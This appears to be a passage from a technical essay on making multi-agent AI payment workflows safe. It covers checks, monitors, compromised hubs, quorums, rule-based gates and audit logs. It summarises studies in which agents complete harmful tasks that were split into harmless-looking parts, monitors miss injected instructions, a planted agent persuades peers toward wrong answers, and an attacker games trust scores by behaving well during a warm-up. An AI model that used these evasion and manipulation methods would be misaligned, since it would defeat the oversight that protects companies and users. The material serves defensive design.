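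The company sets aside 25 calls for a random sample of the payments it would otherwise not check. The other 225 calls cover all 40 payments with new or changed accounts, all 160 large payments with unanimous approval, and 25 of the payments with split votes. These 225 calls prevent an expected loss of about €58,800 a month, while checking 225 payments at random would prevent about €18,200. Payments with split votes have the highest error rate but are third in priority because the amounts are smaller.

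The random sample tests the estimates, especially for unanimous approvals. But at an error rate of 1%, 25 calls a month would find only one error every four months on average, so the company also needs to count the wrong payments that suppliers and the bank report, and to recalculate the table when the numbers change.

The company also has to decide in advance how far to roll back after a rejection. *Meta-Agent* (2026) separates local errors, where an agent had correct inputs but got its part wrong, from structural errors, where the division of the task was wrong. If the supplier agent misread the register, only its output and the payment draft need redoing. If no agent had the job of checking a changed bank account, repeating the same steps won't help, and the company has to change the workflow. In both cases, any approval of the old draft should lapse so the payment agent can't use it for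 the new one.

The 250 calls may run out before the end of the month. If a supplier then changes its bank account, the payment tool should hold the payment until a manager authorises another call.

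## Giving each overseer enough of the task to judge it

A well-timed check still fails if the checker can't see what makes the action wrong. When the manager asks the system to pay his own shell company, each worker gets a routine part of the task and has no reason to refuse. The orchestrator sees the whole request but may divide it up without judging its purpose.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves the general point that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in practice.

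### The same request in different structures

Hagag and colleagues gave harmful requests to systems working in a web browser, a programming sandbox and a desktop environment. They compared 13 configurations using six models, but did not use every model in every environment. Each run had one of four outcomes: a refusal during planning, a refusal by an agent that had already received its part of the task, some harmful actions that did not complete the task, or a completed harmful task. The table gives the share of harmful tasks completed with GPT-4o.

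| Structure | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous structure for browser tasks, but for code it was the least dangerous of the three structures with four specialists. This depends largely on how much of the task's purpose is visible in each part. In the browser, one specialist only clicked, another only filled in text, and the other two scrolled and navigated. Each started with an empty context and saw only the orchestrator's latest instruction, such as which sentence to type into which field. Mesh agents could see the goal, and Hagag and colleagues suggest this made them more likely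 to recognise harm.

On the code tasks, the specialists designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program. A programming instruction reveals more about its purpose than a click does, and the star's specialists refused 51 of the 119 code tasks that got past planning, compared with only 2 of 55 in the browser. The chain probably did badly on code because its first agent turned the request into a technical specification, which looked like ordinary engineering to the agents after it. The ranking of the structures on the desktop tasks means little, since the four other than the one-executor star all completed between two and seven of the 44 tasks.

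The specialists' narrow view explains only part of the problem. In the browser star, the orchestrator received the full request but refused only 45% of requests during planning, compared with 75% for a single agent. An orchestrator that handed its plan to one executor refused 94%. Choosing the next specialist for each small step apparently made the model less likely to judge the request as a whole. None of the prompts told any agent to consider safety, so an instruction to assess the complete request before dividing it might help, but Hagag and colleagues did not test this.

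An agent can be called a reviewer and still approve harmful work. The code reviewer was told to check the function's signature, features, imports and logic, and in one published transcript it confirmed that a harmful program was correct. A payment reviewer told only to compare amounts would likewise approve the manager's fraud.

### Shared memory and stronger models

Hagag and colleagues also let all agents see the complete history of actions and reasoning. With GPT-4o, this had little effect on completed harm in the browser. On code tasks, completed harm rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. On desktop tasks, it stayed the same in the star and rose from 13.6% to 18.2% in the mesh. All of these changes are small enough to be chance. Sharing the history clearly helped with ordinary work in one case, raising the browser mesh's completion of harmless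 tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%. More context may therefore be worth having, but it did not lead workers to act as checkers.

GPT-5.4 was much harder to misuse. In the configurations that varied the agents' roles, it completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the code tasks. In the chain, it completed two of 160 code tasks. Its completion rate on desktop tasks ranged from 6.8% to 15.9%, compared with 11.4% for a single agent. It refused nearly all the code tasks during planning, when it still had the complete request.

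An attacker can remove that advantage by dividing the task before submitting it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful tasks. Six refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the agents received the same tasks as separate, harmless-looking parts, with the conversation history cleared after each part, these six refused only 5.5% to 16.6%. They fully completed 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones. These were single agents, but a specialist that sees only its own instruction is in much the same position, and better safety training evidently can't replace the context it lacks.

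Hagag and colleagues studied only malicious users, not injected instructions or compromised agents, and none of the systems they tested had a dedicated verifier. Their study therefore measures what orchestrators and workers fail to detect. A verifier that receives the original request might do much better.

### Judging the accumulated sequence

Several recent studies test verifiers that follow a run as it develops, and usually call them monitors. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), a study of checks on tool use, most production safeguards judge one call at a time.

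In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much a checker gains from knowing a workflow's history. They wrote 100 pairs of office workflows, with both workflows in a pair ending in the same action, such as submitting a form to a partner. In one version an earlier event made the action a violation of company policy, and in the other the action was permissible. A checker that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations. One that first reconstructed the state of the workflow from the earlier steps and the company's records caught 96%, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the permissible versions.

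The 9% partly reflects the study's design, since Cong and colleagues chose cases where neither the final action nor any single step reveals the violation. More surprisingly, access to the history helped little by itself. A rule-based guard that read the earlier steps without reconstructing the state still missed 92% of the violations, which fits the weak effect of shared memory in the experiments by Hagag and colleagues.

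*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors on two kinds of misuse: harmful tasks that a user has split into parts, and malicious instructions that reach the agent through a tool. It sets the monitors' thresholds so that at most 10% of harmless runs trigger an alarm.

| What the monitor saw and judged | Split tasks detected | Injected instructions detected |
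|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, judged by its action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Full history, judged by the combined intent of the tasks | 95.6% | Could not stay within the limit on false alarms |
| Full history, judged by the agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

A monitor limited to single messages did far better here than the 9% in the previous study, probably because it could flag any step and some steps looked suspicious on their own.

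The second row shows that a monitor's performance depends heavily on the question it has to answer. Both the harmful and the harmless runs in the injection test contained malicious text, but in the harmless ones the agent ignored it. A monitor that looks for malicious content can't tell these cases apart, and it scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the payment system, the monitor should judge whether the payment agent is about to follow a hidden instruction in an invoice, not whether the invoice contains one.

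Even the better monitors often raised alarms at the wrong time. Those that judged actions raised their first alarm after the first harmful step but before the task was complete in only 33% to 50% of the split tasks. Most of their other alarms came too early, often during preparatory work. They also frequently flagged runs in which the agent refused to do anything harmful. A company can tolerate an early hold on a payment more easily than a late one, but someone has to resolve each unnecessary hold.

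Suppose 5 of the company's 1,000 monthly payments are fraudulent and the monitors perform as they did on the split tasks. The monitor that reads the full history would catch 4.8 frauds on average, compared with 3.9 for the other, and either could raise about 100 false alarms. Checking every alarm by phone would use about 40% of the 250 expensive checks, so the company should probably set a stricter threshold for alarms or use cheap database checks to resolve some of them first.

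All the transcripts used by Pramod and colleagues involved a single agent, and one model wrote most of their text. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern when harmful code is distributed among several agents. Monitors that checked each message or step separately lost the ability to detect the harmful code as its parts looked more ordinary, but monitors that saw the assembled result could detect it. One such monitor, trained only on harmless traffic, scored 0.874 on the same scale from chance to perfect separation. This supports checking the assembled result, but doesn't give a detection rate that a company could use in its own calculations.

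### What each checker must see

Cong and colleagues reconstruct the state from a fixed set of facts: the accumulated content, the documents produced, the destination, the approvals, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the work still serves the user's request. A similar list for the supplier payment might look like this:

| Information | What it lets the checker judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
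| Original request and requester | Whether the purpose is acceptable | The manager asks for the payment himself |
| Plan | Whether the parts serve the request and leave no risk unchecked | No agent has the job of looking for conflicts of interest |
| Earlier actions and approvals | Whether separate steps add up to something forbidden | The same manager added the supplier last week |
| Exact proposed action | What will happen if the tool proceeds | €12,400 to a particular bank account |
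| Intended effect | Who benefits, and whether the company wants that | The manager owns the company that receives the money |
| Applicable policy | Which facts make the action forbidden | Nobody may approve payments to their own company |

The original request has to reach the checker directly. If the orchestrator summarises it, the checker sees only what the orchestrator considered relevant. Facts about earlier actions should come from the tools' records, because a worker's claim that a director approved a payment does not prove that the director approved it.

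The checker then needs these facts in a usable form. Suppose payments above €10,000 require a director's signature, and the manager submits two invoices of €6,200 for the same job. Each payment looks fine alone. A program can add them up and report "€12,400 for this order, no director's signature", and a simple rule can then stop the second payment. This is much more reliable than giving a language model 40 pages of logs and hoping it adds up the invoices.

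In a hub-and-verifier structure, one verifier receives all this information. With a two-of-three quorum, if only the supplier agent can see who owns the shell company, the invoice and order agents can approve the payment without its signature. The company must either show all three signers the information that decides the case or let the supplier agent veto payments that involve a conflict of interest.

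A company can test whether a checker uses the history with the paired design from Cong and colleagues. It submits the same payment draft twice, once with a director's approval in the records and once without. If the verdict is the same both times, the checker isn't taking the approval into account, regardless of the instructions in its prompt.

### Limiting what the checker reads

Giving overseers more context also exposes more data when one of them is compromised. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) assumes that a compromised agent can see the user's initial task and all intermediate results passed to it. If every peer receives the full payment file, an attacker who compromises any one of them can see contracts, bank details and perhaps an employee's private business interests. A single verifier keeps this material in fewer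 places but is a more valuable target for attackers.

For many checks, the checker needs only a single fact from a document. A program with access to the ownership records can tell the checker whether the requester has an interest in the supplier, without revealing his other holdings. When the checker needs text, one model can select the relevant passages and another can judge them. Pramod and colleagues found that this arrangement detected 93.2% of split tasks and 99.5% of injected instructions, almost as many as a monitor that judged actions with the full history. The first model still has to read everything, so this protects the second model more than it protects privacy.

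Limiting what the verifier reads gives an attacker less text through which to influence it. Hidden instructions in an invoice may steer a verifier just as they steer a worker. The model that reads the invoice should therefore have no power to approve payments. It can return the supplier's name, the amount and the account number in fixed fields, and an ordinary program can reject anything that doesn't fit. The verifier should open the original invoice only when a field is missing or disputed, and should treat any instructions in it as data.

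Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that detecting misuse split across requests requires a record of each user's past requests and the system's responses, but they acknowledge that an attacker may evade detection by switching accounts. For payments, the record should therefore also group actions by supplier, bank account and purchase order, so that it links two employees who each submit half of the same job. The company must also decide how far back the record should go. A fraud spread over a longer period will still get through, but a longer record means keeping more information about employees who did nothing wrong.

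Checking the state is fairly cheap if the company reserves it for important actions. In an audit of a deployed marketing agent, Cong and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.43 seconds and a cost of $0.0028 per checked action. They recommend checking actions with outside effects before execution and sampling internal actions or checking them later. Rereading a long history after every step would cost much more, since a coding session can exceed 100,000 tokens. *AgentTrust* stores earlier assessments and evaluates only the new text where possible. A payment system could do the same, but should repeat the full check whenever the amount, recipient or purpose changes.

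## Protecting the central verifier

A verifier that sees the whole task can still fail in four ways. It can misjudge a draft, the documents it reads can manipulate it, an adversary can take over its host or credentials, or it can be down when the company needs it. The table compares what each failure does to the payment system with a single verifier and with a two-of-three quorum.

| Failure | Single verifier as a gate | Two-of-three quorum of peers |
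|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | The wrong payment goes out, because nobody checks after the verifier | Two peers must make the same mistake |
| Manipulation through what it reads | One doctored document can be enough | The document must sway two peers |
| Takeover of its host or credentials | The adversary can approve any draft or block all of them | The adversary needs two keys to approve a false draft |
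| Unavailability | All payments wait, or go out unchecked | The other two peers carry on, but must agree |

The quorum loses its advantage in the first two rows if the peers fail in the same way, and in the last two if they run on the same server.

### How much one compromised node can sway the others

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, calculate how far one stubborn agent can pull the opinion of a group. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people influence each other. Each agent $i$ starts with a prior belief $s_i$, such as the probability that a payment is correct. After every round of discussion, its new belief is a weighted average of its prior, its current belief and the beliefs of its neighbours:

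$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}b_j(t)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the agent's attachment to its prior, $\alpha_i$ its resistance to its peers, and $w_{ij}$ the share of its attention that it gives to neighbour $j$. The discussion has settled when the beliefs stop changing. Setting $b_i(t+1)=b_i(t)$ and giving all honest agents the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ leads to

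$$b_i=(1-\psi)s_i+\psi\sum_j w_{ij}b_j,\qquad \psi=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

The agent's susceptibility $\psi$ is the weight that its neighbours end up having against its own prior. An agent that gives equal weight to its prior, its current belief and its neighbours has a susceptibility of 0.5.

Suppose an adversary controls one agent and holds its belief fixed. The agent's share of the outcome, $r$, is how far the group's average belief moves when that fixed value changes by one unit.

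If the attacker is the hub of a star, the other $N-1$ agents hear nobody else, and each adopts a share $\psi$ of the attacker's belief. Averaging over all $N$ agents, including the attacker itself, gives

$$r_{\text{hub}}=\frac{1+(N-1)\psi}{N}$$

In a full mesh, each honest agent gives the attacker a weight $w$ and its honest peers the remaining $1-w$. Those peers have also absorbed some of the attacker's belief. If $x$ is the attacker's share in an honest agent's belief, then $x=\psi(w+(1-w)x)$, and therefore

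$$x=\frac{\psi w}{1-\psi(1-w)},\qquad r_{\text{mesh}}=\frac{1+(N-1)x}{N}$$

An attacker at a leaf of the star, in a worker's position, can reach the other workers only through the honest hub. If its share in the hub's belief is $y$, its share in a worker's belief is $\psi y$. Then $y=\psi(w+(1-w)\psi y)$, so

$$y=\frac{\psi w}{1-\psi^2(1-w)},\qquad r_{\text{leaf}}=\frac{1+y+(N-2)\psi y}{N}$$

With six agents, a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal attention to every neighbour ($w=0.2$), the shares are about 0.58 at the hub, 0.31 in the mesh and 0.23 at a leaf. The table lists the shares for other group sizes.

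| Agents | Attacker at the hub | Attacker in a mesh | Attacker at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Adding agents helps in a mesh because each honest newcomer takes some attention away from the attacker. In a star with a compromised hub, the newcomer hears only the attacker, so the attacker's share of the outcome never falls below $\psi$. The mesh dilutes the attacker's influence only if agents spread their attention evenly. If an attacker is persuasive enough to keep a fifth of everyone's attention as the group grows, its share of the outcome never falls below 17%.

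### One attacker among six agents

Abedini and colleagues then tested groups of six agents, one of which was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and persuade the others. The groups discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool, with five possible answers each, for ten rounds. An attack succeeded on an honest agent if the agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The researchers counted only questions that the group got right without an attacker.

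The attack's success rate was 0.65 from the hub, 0.33 in the mesh and 0.24 from a leaf. Each individual model's row averages its results over both sets of questions and four ways of instructing the honest agents.

| Model | Hub | Mesh | Leaf | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 55% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 6% |
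| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 52% |
| All six | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% |

The last column answers a question that the separate rates leave open. A star is worse than a mesh if the adversary gets the hub and better if the adversary gets a worker, so the comparison depends on how often the compromised node is the hub. If that happens in a share $h$ of cases, the average success rate in the star is $0.65h+0.24(1-h)$. This is below the mesh's 0.33 when

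$$h<\frac{0.33-0.24}{0.65-0.24}\approx 0.22$$

If an adversary takes over one of the six agents at random, it gets the hub 17% of the time, and the star does slightly better, at 0.31. But an adversary who can choose will target the hub, so the star is the better option only if the company protects its hub well enough that a worker is far more likely to be taken over than the hub.

I wouldn't rely on the 22% break-even for any particular system. With three of the models, it is so low that the mesh is better even against a random takeover, and with the other three it is 35% or more. The break-even should also fall as the group grows. In the formulas, it is 22% for six agents, the same as in the experiment, but only about 7% for 20.

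Abedini and colleagues fitted the formulas to the first part of a discussion, and the formulas then accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the agents' beliefs in the last three rounds. However, the prompts told the agents how readily to change their minds, in some cases with percentages. A simple averaging rule might fit less well without such instructions.

The hub in this experiment takes part in a discussion but does not approve or veto the result, so the 0.65 is not the chance that a compromised verifier lets a false payment through. A compromised verifier could approve every false draft that reached it, while a compromised worker couldn't persuade an honest verifier to skip comparing two account numbers. The difference in harm between compromising the centre and compromising a worker is therefore probably larger when the centre is a verifier than when it is a hub that debates.

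One published example shows what goes wrong when an attacker can persuade the hub. The agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five honest agents started with the right answer. The attacker, at a leaf, argued for a tool called petFood. The hub accepted this answer after one round and the other four honest agents after two, and all five kept it to the end.

Instructing the honest agents to be moderately rather than highly agreeable lowered the attack's success from 0.80 to 0.51 at the hub, from 0.38 to 0.27 in the mesh and from 0.31 to 0.17 at a leaf. The drawback in a discussion is that less agreeable agents also resist good arguments. A verifier doesn't need to reach a consensus, so it can check the draft against the documents and ignore the workers' attempts to persuade it.

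A network of peer agents can still have a centre that needs protecting. In *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, Calin (2026) mapped the connections among 626 agents on a peer network that Calin's company runs. Agents most often had three links, but one had 39 without being designed as a hub. The network also relied on a central registry for addresses and connections. The messages were encrypted, so the map can't show whether the best-connected agents had much influence.

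### Giving less weight to unreliable agents

The formulas also suggest a defence that reduces the attention $w$ the attacker receives. Abedini and colleagues tried this by giving every agent a trust score. The system's owner occasionally asks questions with known answers and records each agent's answer before that agent hears the others. In later discussions, the agents see each speaker's score next to its message and are instructed to follow the agents with the highest scores.

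They tested three versions. The warm-up version sets the scores with ten questions and then freezes them. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so one that answers 80% correctly gets 0.64. The second version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. The third starts with a warm-up and continues with random updates. The table shows the average results for the five models they report.

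| Defence | Attacker that always defends a wrong answer | Attacker that behaves well during the warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | No warm-up to exploit |
| Random updates | 0.12 | No warm-up to exploit |
| Warm-up, then frozen scores | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Warm-up and random updates | Not reported | 0.22 |

Frozen trust scores work very well against a naive attacker but fail badly against one that earns a high score first and then exploits it. Random updates after the warm-up undo most of the damage, but on average they only return the success rate to its level with no defence. Two models did better than without trust scores, and three did worse. Abedini and colleagues consider the combined version an effective countermeasure, which seems too generous given these results, although they did assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows when the warm-up takes place.

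Besides extra tokens, the defence needs somebody to supply correct answers for a fifth of the questions and a central owner to keep the scores where no agent can alter them. This gives the mesh a trusted centre, which needs protection like any other. A company could use old invoices with known outcomes as test questions, but a compromised agent might handle those correctly and misbehave only on one large payment. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target decisions that the tests don't cover.

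### What a trusted gate needs

Computer security has dealt with trusted central components for over fifty years. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that decides whether a program may access a resource. The monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

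A gate in front of the payment tool does not meet the first requirement if the payment agent can also pay through a browser that is logged in to the company's bank. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor at the point where the agent's machine exchanges data with the outside world, with no other channel available. A monitor in front of the tools can check only the actions that the agent declares.

*Agenra* (2026) addresses tampering by letting agents propose tool calls but not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. The small core that makes the decisions comes with proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Even with these proofs, the monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and it can follow its lookup rule correctly but get the wrong address from a compromised directory. If an adversary can edit the supplier register, even a flawless monitor will approve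 payments to the adversary's account. The register therefore needs its own protection, such as a second person who confirms every change of account.

A language model can't meet the third requirement, because nobody can analyse or test it completely. According to *Tether* (2026), many production systems nevertheless use a second model to review an agent's commands before they run. *Tether*'s own monitor relies on formal rules. It uses the operating system's records to determine whether a command reads, copies or uploads something, because a command's wording can be ambiguous. Payments are easier to check, because the amount and the recipient are explicit.

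The company can still use a model if it gives the final decision to a small program. The program releases a payment only if its own rules are satisfied and the model has not blocked the payment. A manipulated model could then fail to block a bad payment, or block every payment, but it couldn't send money to an account that isn't in the register.

### Replacing judgement with rules

The verifier relies less on the model when the small program does more of the work. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend ordinary algorithms for deterministic tasks, because fewer model calls give an attacker fewer targets. An attacker can't persuade a program that compares the invoice total with the purchase order, but the person who writes the program can still get the rule wrong.

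Maat, the rule-based gate, illustrates both points. Elina tested it in 522 trials of workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Of its 94 halts, 45 stopped a planted error, 13 stopped an error that nobody had planted, 35 were false alarms, and one was a justified request for help. In an insurance workflow, it blocked a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810.

The false alarms all came from faults in the gate, not from the agents.

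| Cause | False alarms |
|---|---|
| A circuit breaker kept its state from earlier trials and made later checks too strict | 22 |
| The gate treated a legitimately empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing work | 8 |
| The gate compared a correctly denied claim with the amount due for a valid one | 4 |
| The gate read transaction counts as tax rates | 1 |

A circuit breaker cuts off an agent that keeps failing. When tested alone, it never tripped on a healthy system, but it caused most of the false alarms when it ran with the other checks. Rules evidently need to be tested together as well as alone.

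A wrong rule fails the same way every time, so it is easier to find and fix than a model's occasional lapse. But until someone fixes it, it stops every payment of that kind. Elina has since repaired the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet done a new live run. The trials also provide little evidence about security, because they used errors planted in the workflows and did not include attacks on the gate. Elina developed Maat and keeps its internals secret, so a full independent test is impossible.

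A company can limit the harm from bad rules by first running each new rule in a warning mode that only records what the rule would have stopped. Bad rules can also weaken security. *Protection of Information*, a set of notes on classic security principles, warns that users find a way around a mechanism that is too inconvenient. If the gate keeps stopping correct payments, employees will start paying suppliers through the bank's website.

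### Separating the verifier and limiting its powers

If the orchestrator is also the verifier, an adversary who controls it can write a false draft and approve it. The verifier should therefore run on a different host, with its own credentials and without the orchestrator's conversation history. Two experiments support this. Attacks from the hub had a high success rate, and errors that Xie and colleagues planted at the hub reached every agent. Neither experiment compared a separate verifier with a combined one, so a company can't use them to estimate how large the benefit is.

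Separation works best with least privilege, which means giving each component only the powers it needs. The verifier needs to read the case and sign or refuse the draft. It doesn't need to edit the draft, write to the supplier register, send email or use the payment tool. With these limits, a stolen verifier credential is still dangerous, but the thief must also get a false draft into the system.

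An agent's powers can also shrink during a task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that keeps a list of the tools an agent may use and removes some of them once the agent reads untrusted content. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) adds that the restriction must come before the first untrusted read. If the invoice agent opens a doctored invoice while it still has access to the payment tool, removing the tool one step later may be too late. Both papers prove which arrangements are sound in formal models of agents, but they don't measure how often real attacks succeed.

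The verifier's inputs need limits as well. The text that a model judges can sway its verdict because, as Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, agents receive data and instructions in the same natural language. Passing the verifier fixed fields instead of the original invoice removes most of that text. But a field can have the right format and still contain what the attacker wants. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* accordingly assumes that the attacker can choose every answer from the quarantined model, which reads untrusted content in place of the acting agent. Fixed fields therefore don't replace the comparison with the register.

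Wibowo and Polyzos describe two further problems that build up over time. A long conversation can push safety instructions out of the text a model can still see, and false records in long-term memory can distort later decisions. A verifier can avoid both by starting every payment with a fresh context containing its full instructions, and by using no memory that workers can write to.

### Signatures, attestation and replicas

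The verifier's verdict still has to reach the payment tool unchanged. The verifier can sign it with a secret key, and the tool can check the signature before it pays. The signature should cover the exact amount and recipient, the draft version, an expiry time and a single-use number. The orchestrator then can't change the amount after approval or reuse the approval for a second payment. A signature gives no protection if the verifier approved the wrong draft or an adversary controls the key.

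Attestation detects whether someone has replaced the verifier's software. Special hardware on the host measures the running program and signs the result. The payment tool accepts verdicts only from a version the company has approved. An approved program can still contain a mistake, and a model running inside it can still pass a doctored invoice as genuine.

The case for both measures rests more on design reasoning than on experiments with agents. Lamport and colleagues proved what unforgeable signatures make possible, and Mostafavi proposes a defence for agent systems that includes signed records and a way for nodes to agree even when some send false information. Neither estimates how many wrong payments a company would avoid.

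Replicated verifiers can help against both takeover and outages, depending on how many must approve. Suppose an adversary has a 2% chance of taking over each verifier, and each verifier is down 1% of the time, all independently. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds for any small probabilities.

| Approvals required | Adversary can approve a false payment | Too few verifiers running |
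|---|---|---|
| One verifier, no replica | 2% | 1% |
| Either of two | 4.0% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.03% |

A standby that can approve payments alone nearly eliminates outages, but it gives an adversary two targets instead of one. Requiring both verifiers to approve each payment makes compromise harder but outages more likely. Requiring approval from two of three verifiers reduces both risks compared with a single verifier, but it takes three times as much checking.

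The gains depend heavily on the replicas failing independently. If all three run on one host and an adversary has a 0.5% chance of taking it over, the risk under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%. The first step should therefore be to put the replicas on separate hosts under different administrators. Separate hosts do not prevent the same mistake from occurring in several replicas, so the replicas should also rely on different evidence.

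### When the verifier is down

Replicas make outages rarer, but the payment tool still needs a rule for when too few verifiers respond. *Protection of Information* lists the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to deny access unless something grants it. Under this principle, the tool makes no payment without approval.

Stopping everything can cost more than it saves. Skipping the check costs an average of $(e-v)L$ per payment, the same quantity the company used to rank its phone calls. Suppose the verifier reduces errors from 1% to 0.2%, the company loses the full amount of a wrong payment, and delaying a payment by a day costs €20 in late fees and annoyed suppliers. For a payment of €1,500, skipping the check costs €12 on average, so it is slightly better to pay. For a payment of €25,000, it costs €200, so the company should wait.

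This calculation assumes that the outage is an accident. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that attackers can exhaust a model's resources, and an adversary who knows that small payments go through unchecked has a reason to do so. The error rate on ordinary days then doesn't predict the losses. Any exception should apply only to accounts that the company has paid before, with a limit on each payment and on the daily total. With a daily limit of €5,000, an adversary who disables the verifier can steal at most €5,000 a day this way.

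*Kairos* describes a middle way between stopping all work and making unchecked payments. An agent continues working while the system holds back the outside effects of its actions until a check has approved them. During an outage, the agents could read invoices, match orders and prepare drafts, and only the transfers would wait. If the verifier later rejects a transfer, the system has to notify the agents, or they may carry on as if the supplier had been paid.

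The held payments then form a queue, and the verifier needs spare capacity to clear it. A company with 1,000 payments a month makes about 50 per working day. If its verifier can check 60 a day, catching up after a one-day outage takes five working days. If it can check 100 a day, catching up takes one. When the verifier is a person, the company therefore needs a trained substitute who can help with the backlog and whose approvals follow the same rules.

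## Keeping a record that can be audited

Some wrong payments will get past any verifier or quorum, and the company then has to find out why. An auditor who wasn't involved must be able to reconstruct the message that led to the payment, who sent it, what information the checker had, what it checked, its verdict and what happened next. Clear explanations, which earned high transparency scores in Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee's experiment, aren't enough for this.

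Suppose a forged invoice asks for €12,400 to an account ending in 4471. The purchase order gives a different account, but the company pays anyway. With a hub, the verifier's log could contain this entry:

| Field | Entry 1042 |
|---|---|
| Message | Draft 3: pay €12,400 to the account ending in 4471 |
| Source | Payment agent, using messages 1036 (amount) and 1039 (account) |
| Information available | Invoice, purchase order, supplier agent's message "account confirmed" |
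| Check made | Amount against the purchase order, account against the supplier agent's message |
| Verdict | Approved at 10:15 by verifier version 12 |
| Resulting action | Transfer at 10:16, with the bank's reference number |

The entry shows that the verifier had the purchase order but used it only to check the amount. If the log recorded only the approval, the auditor couldn't tell whether the verifier lacked the right document or overlooked it, and the two faults need different fixes. Overlooked evidence was common in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

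The company needs the last field to repair errors as well as to assign blame. Wang and colleagues point out that agent software often doesn't record which outside effects an agent has already caused. If such a system goes back to an earlier step after an error, it may pay the same invoice twice.

Each entry should also link to the original documents and messages, because an agent that misreads an invoice may repeat the error in its summary. For *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of multi-agent systems. The developers wanted to start from an overview and then open the raw inputs, outputs and messages behind it. They also wanted to compare several runs of the same task, since the same agents can succeed once and fail the next time. For that comparison, the log has to include the version and settings of every model.

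### One account or several

With a two-of-three quorum, the same payment leaves entries in five separate logs.

| Entry | Written by | Earlier entries used | Basis | Verdict or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-17 | Payment agent | I-8, O-5, S-11 | Results from the other three agents | Submits draft 3 |
| I-9 | Invoice agent | P-17 | Invoice | Signs |
| S-12 | Supplier agent | P-17, I-8 | Invoice agent's message, register not opened | Signs |
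| O-6 | Order agent | P-17 | Purchase order, which gives another account | Refuses |
| T-31 | Payment tool | P-17, I-9, S-12 | Two valid signatures | Transfers €12,400 |

The auditor has to collect these entries and put them in order. The payment tool's entry doesn't list the order agent's refusal, so the refusal played no part in the transfer. But the entries don't show whether the refusal came before the transfer. The order agent's clock may have read 10:14:58 when it refused, and the payment tool's clock 10:15:01 when it paid. If the clocks can differ by five seconds, the refusal may have come too late to stop the payment.

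A hub avoids this problem by numbering messages in the order it receives them. However, it keeps the only log, so if the verifier records that it read a document it never opened, an auditor has no other log to compare. Peer logs take more work to read, but they overlap, so an auditor can check them against each other. For example, if the supplier agent's log refers to a message from the invoice agent, the invoice agent's log should contain that message. If it doesn't, one of the agents has lost or invented a record.

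### What identifiers, signatures and append-only logs prove

The numbers in the third column of that table are causal identifiers. Every message gets its own number and lists the numbers of the messages that its sender used. If one message lists another, directly or through a chain of messages, the auditor knows which came first without checking timestamps. Messages with no such link may have been sent in either order.

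An agent that fills in this list itself can leave something out, so it is safer for the software that runs the agent to list every message the agent could see. Many of those messages may not have influenced the agent. To test whether a particular message mattered, the auditor can rerun the step without it.

In a log, a signature stops the supplier agent from later denying that it approved draft 3, unless someone else had its key.

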